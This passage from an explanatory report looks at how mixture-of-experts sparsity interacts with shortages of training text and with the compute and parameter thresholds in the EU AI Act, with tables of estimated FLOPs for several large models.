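| 5 × 10²⁸ | 580 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

For comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. The unfiltered text of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, came to about 240 trillion tokens before 2023. The essay cites a study in which training on the same text up to about five times was nearly as good as using new data. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens give 200 trillion, half of what the sparse model in the last column would need at the smaller budget.

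The factor of 6 is probably too high for runs this large, because under the scaling laws covered earlier, the extra text that sparse models need shrinks as compute grows. If the factor is close to 1 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a sparse model needs about as many tokens as a dense one, 160 trillion, which four passes over existing datasets would supply.

However, repeating training data may work less well than the essay assumes. The study it cites used dense models, while Jha and colleagues found that MoE models' performance begins to suffer at about four passes. A commenter on the essay also argued that an extra pass might add less with a very large dataset than with a small one, because very large datasets already describe the same facts many times in different words. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

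Sparsity therefore probably brings the shortage forward by less than Nesov calculates. At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, though, even a dense model would need more than twice as much text as that archive contains.

The dense scaling law from the first section gives an estimate of how a text shortage affects a forecast. Suppose a developer starts with a compute-optimal model and then gets no new text. All the extra compute goes into active parameters, so the size penalty shrinks while the data penalty stays the same. The last column of the table converts the resulting loss into the compute that would give the same loss with unlimited text. For comparison, the middle column shows a MoE multiplier that grows by 26% for every tenfold increase in compute when text is plentiful.

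| Years of fivefold growth | Physical compute | Effective compute, growing multiplier | Effective compute, no new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5× | 5.9× | 4.0× |
| 2 | 25× | 35× | 11× |
| 3 | 125× | 203× | 21× |
| 4 | 625× | 1,190× | 31× |

After four years, the growing multiplier has almost doubled effective compute, while the lack of text has cut it by a factor of 20. Without new text, the gain never exceeds about 56×, no matter how much compute the developer adds.

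The real bend should be gentler than the calculated one. The calculation ignores repeated and synthetic text, and commercial developers train well past the compute-optimal point, so the amount of text accounts for less of their remaining loss at the start. Idle experts also lower the loss on a given amount of text. Still, a forecaster with time to model only one of these effects in detail should model the supply of data rather than the growth of the multiplier.

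### Compute and parameters in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models need the strictest oversight. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Providers can estimate the compute from their hardware use or from the model's architecture.

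For a sparse model, the architectural estimate should use active parameters. The choice decides on which side of the line a model falls:

| Model | Total parameters | Training FLOPs | Dense equivalent at a multiplier of 7 | FLOPs if total parameters are used by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
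| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |

All three are below 10²⁵ FLOPs, but estimates based on their total parameters would put them above it. Kimi K3 is probably close to that threshold. With 104 billion active parameters, it would cross it at about 16 trillion training tokens, only slightly more than Kimi K2 used. The hardware estimate for Mistral Large 4 is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, but it is uncertain by a factor of two, so outsiders can't tell whether the model exceeds the threshold.

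The threshold measures physical compute and doesn't account for algorithmic efficiency. It treats a dense model and a sparse one the same if each uses 10²⁵ FLOPs, although the sparse one may be as capable as a dense model trained with 7 × 10²⁵. Josephson notes more generally that algorithmic advances allow significant gains in ability below a threshold that regulators chose with older methods in mind. But a developer can't move a model across the threshold just by adding or removing idle experts.

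Parameter counts have a smaller role in the EU AI Act than training compute does. The Act's recitals say that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as significantly general. Annex XIII lists the number of parameters among the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Neither passage distinguishes total from active parameters.

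Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate text, images or video counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOPs to train. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that this is roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The Commission's experts checked the threshold against eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs to train.

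A model with a billion active parameters reaches 10²³ FLOPs after about 17 trillion tokens. A model with a billion parameters in total that uses 5% of them for each token would need over 330 trillion tokens, so it could meet the billion-parameter description without coming near the compute figure. Switch-C, the extreme case, has 1.57 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times the number in the recital, but Google trained it with at most 8.2 × 10²² FLOPs.

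The total parameter count indicates how much hardware a model needs to run. This matters when a developer releases the weights, because the hardware requirement limits who can use them.
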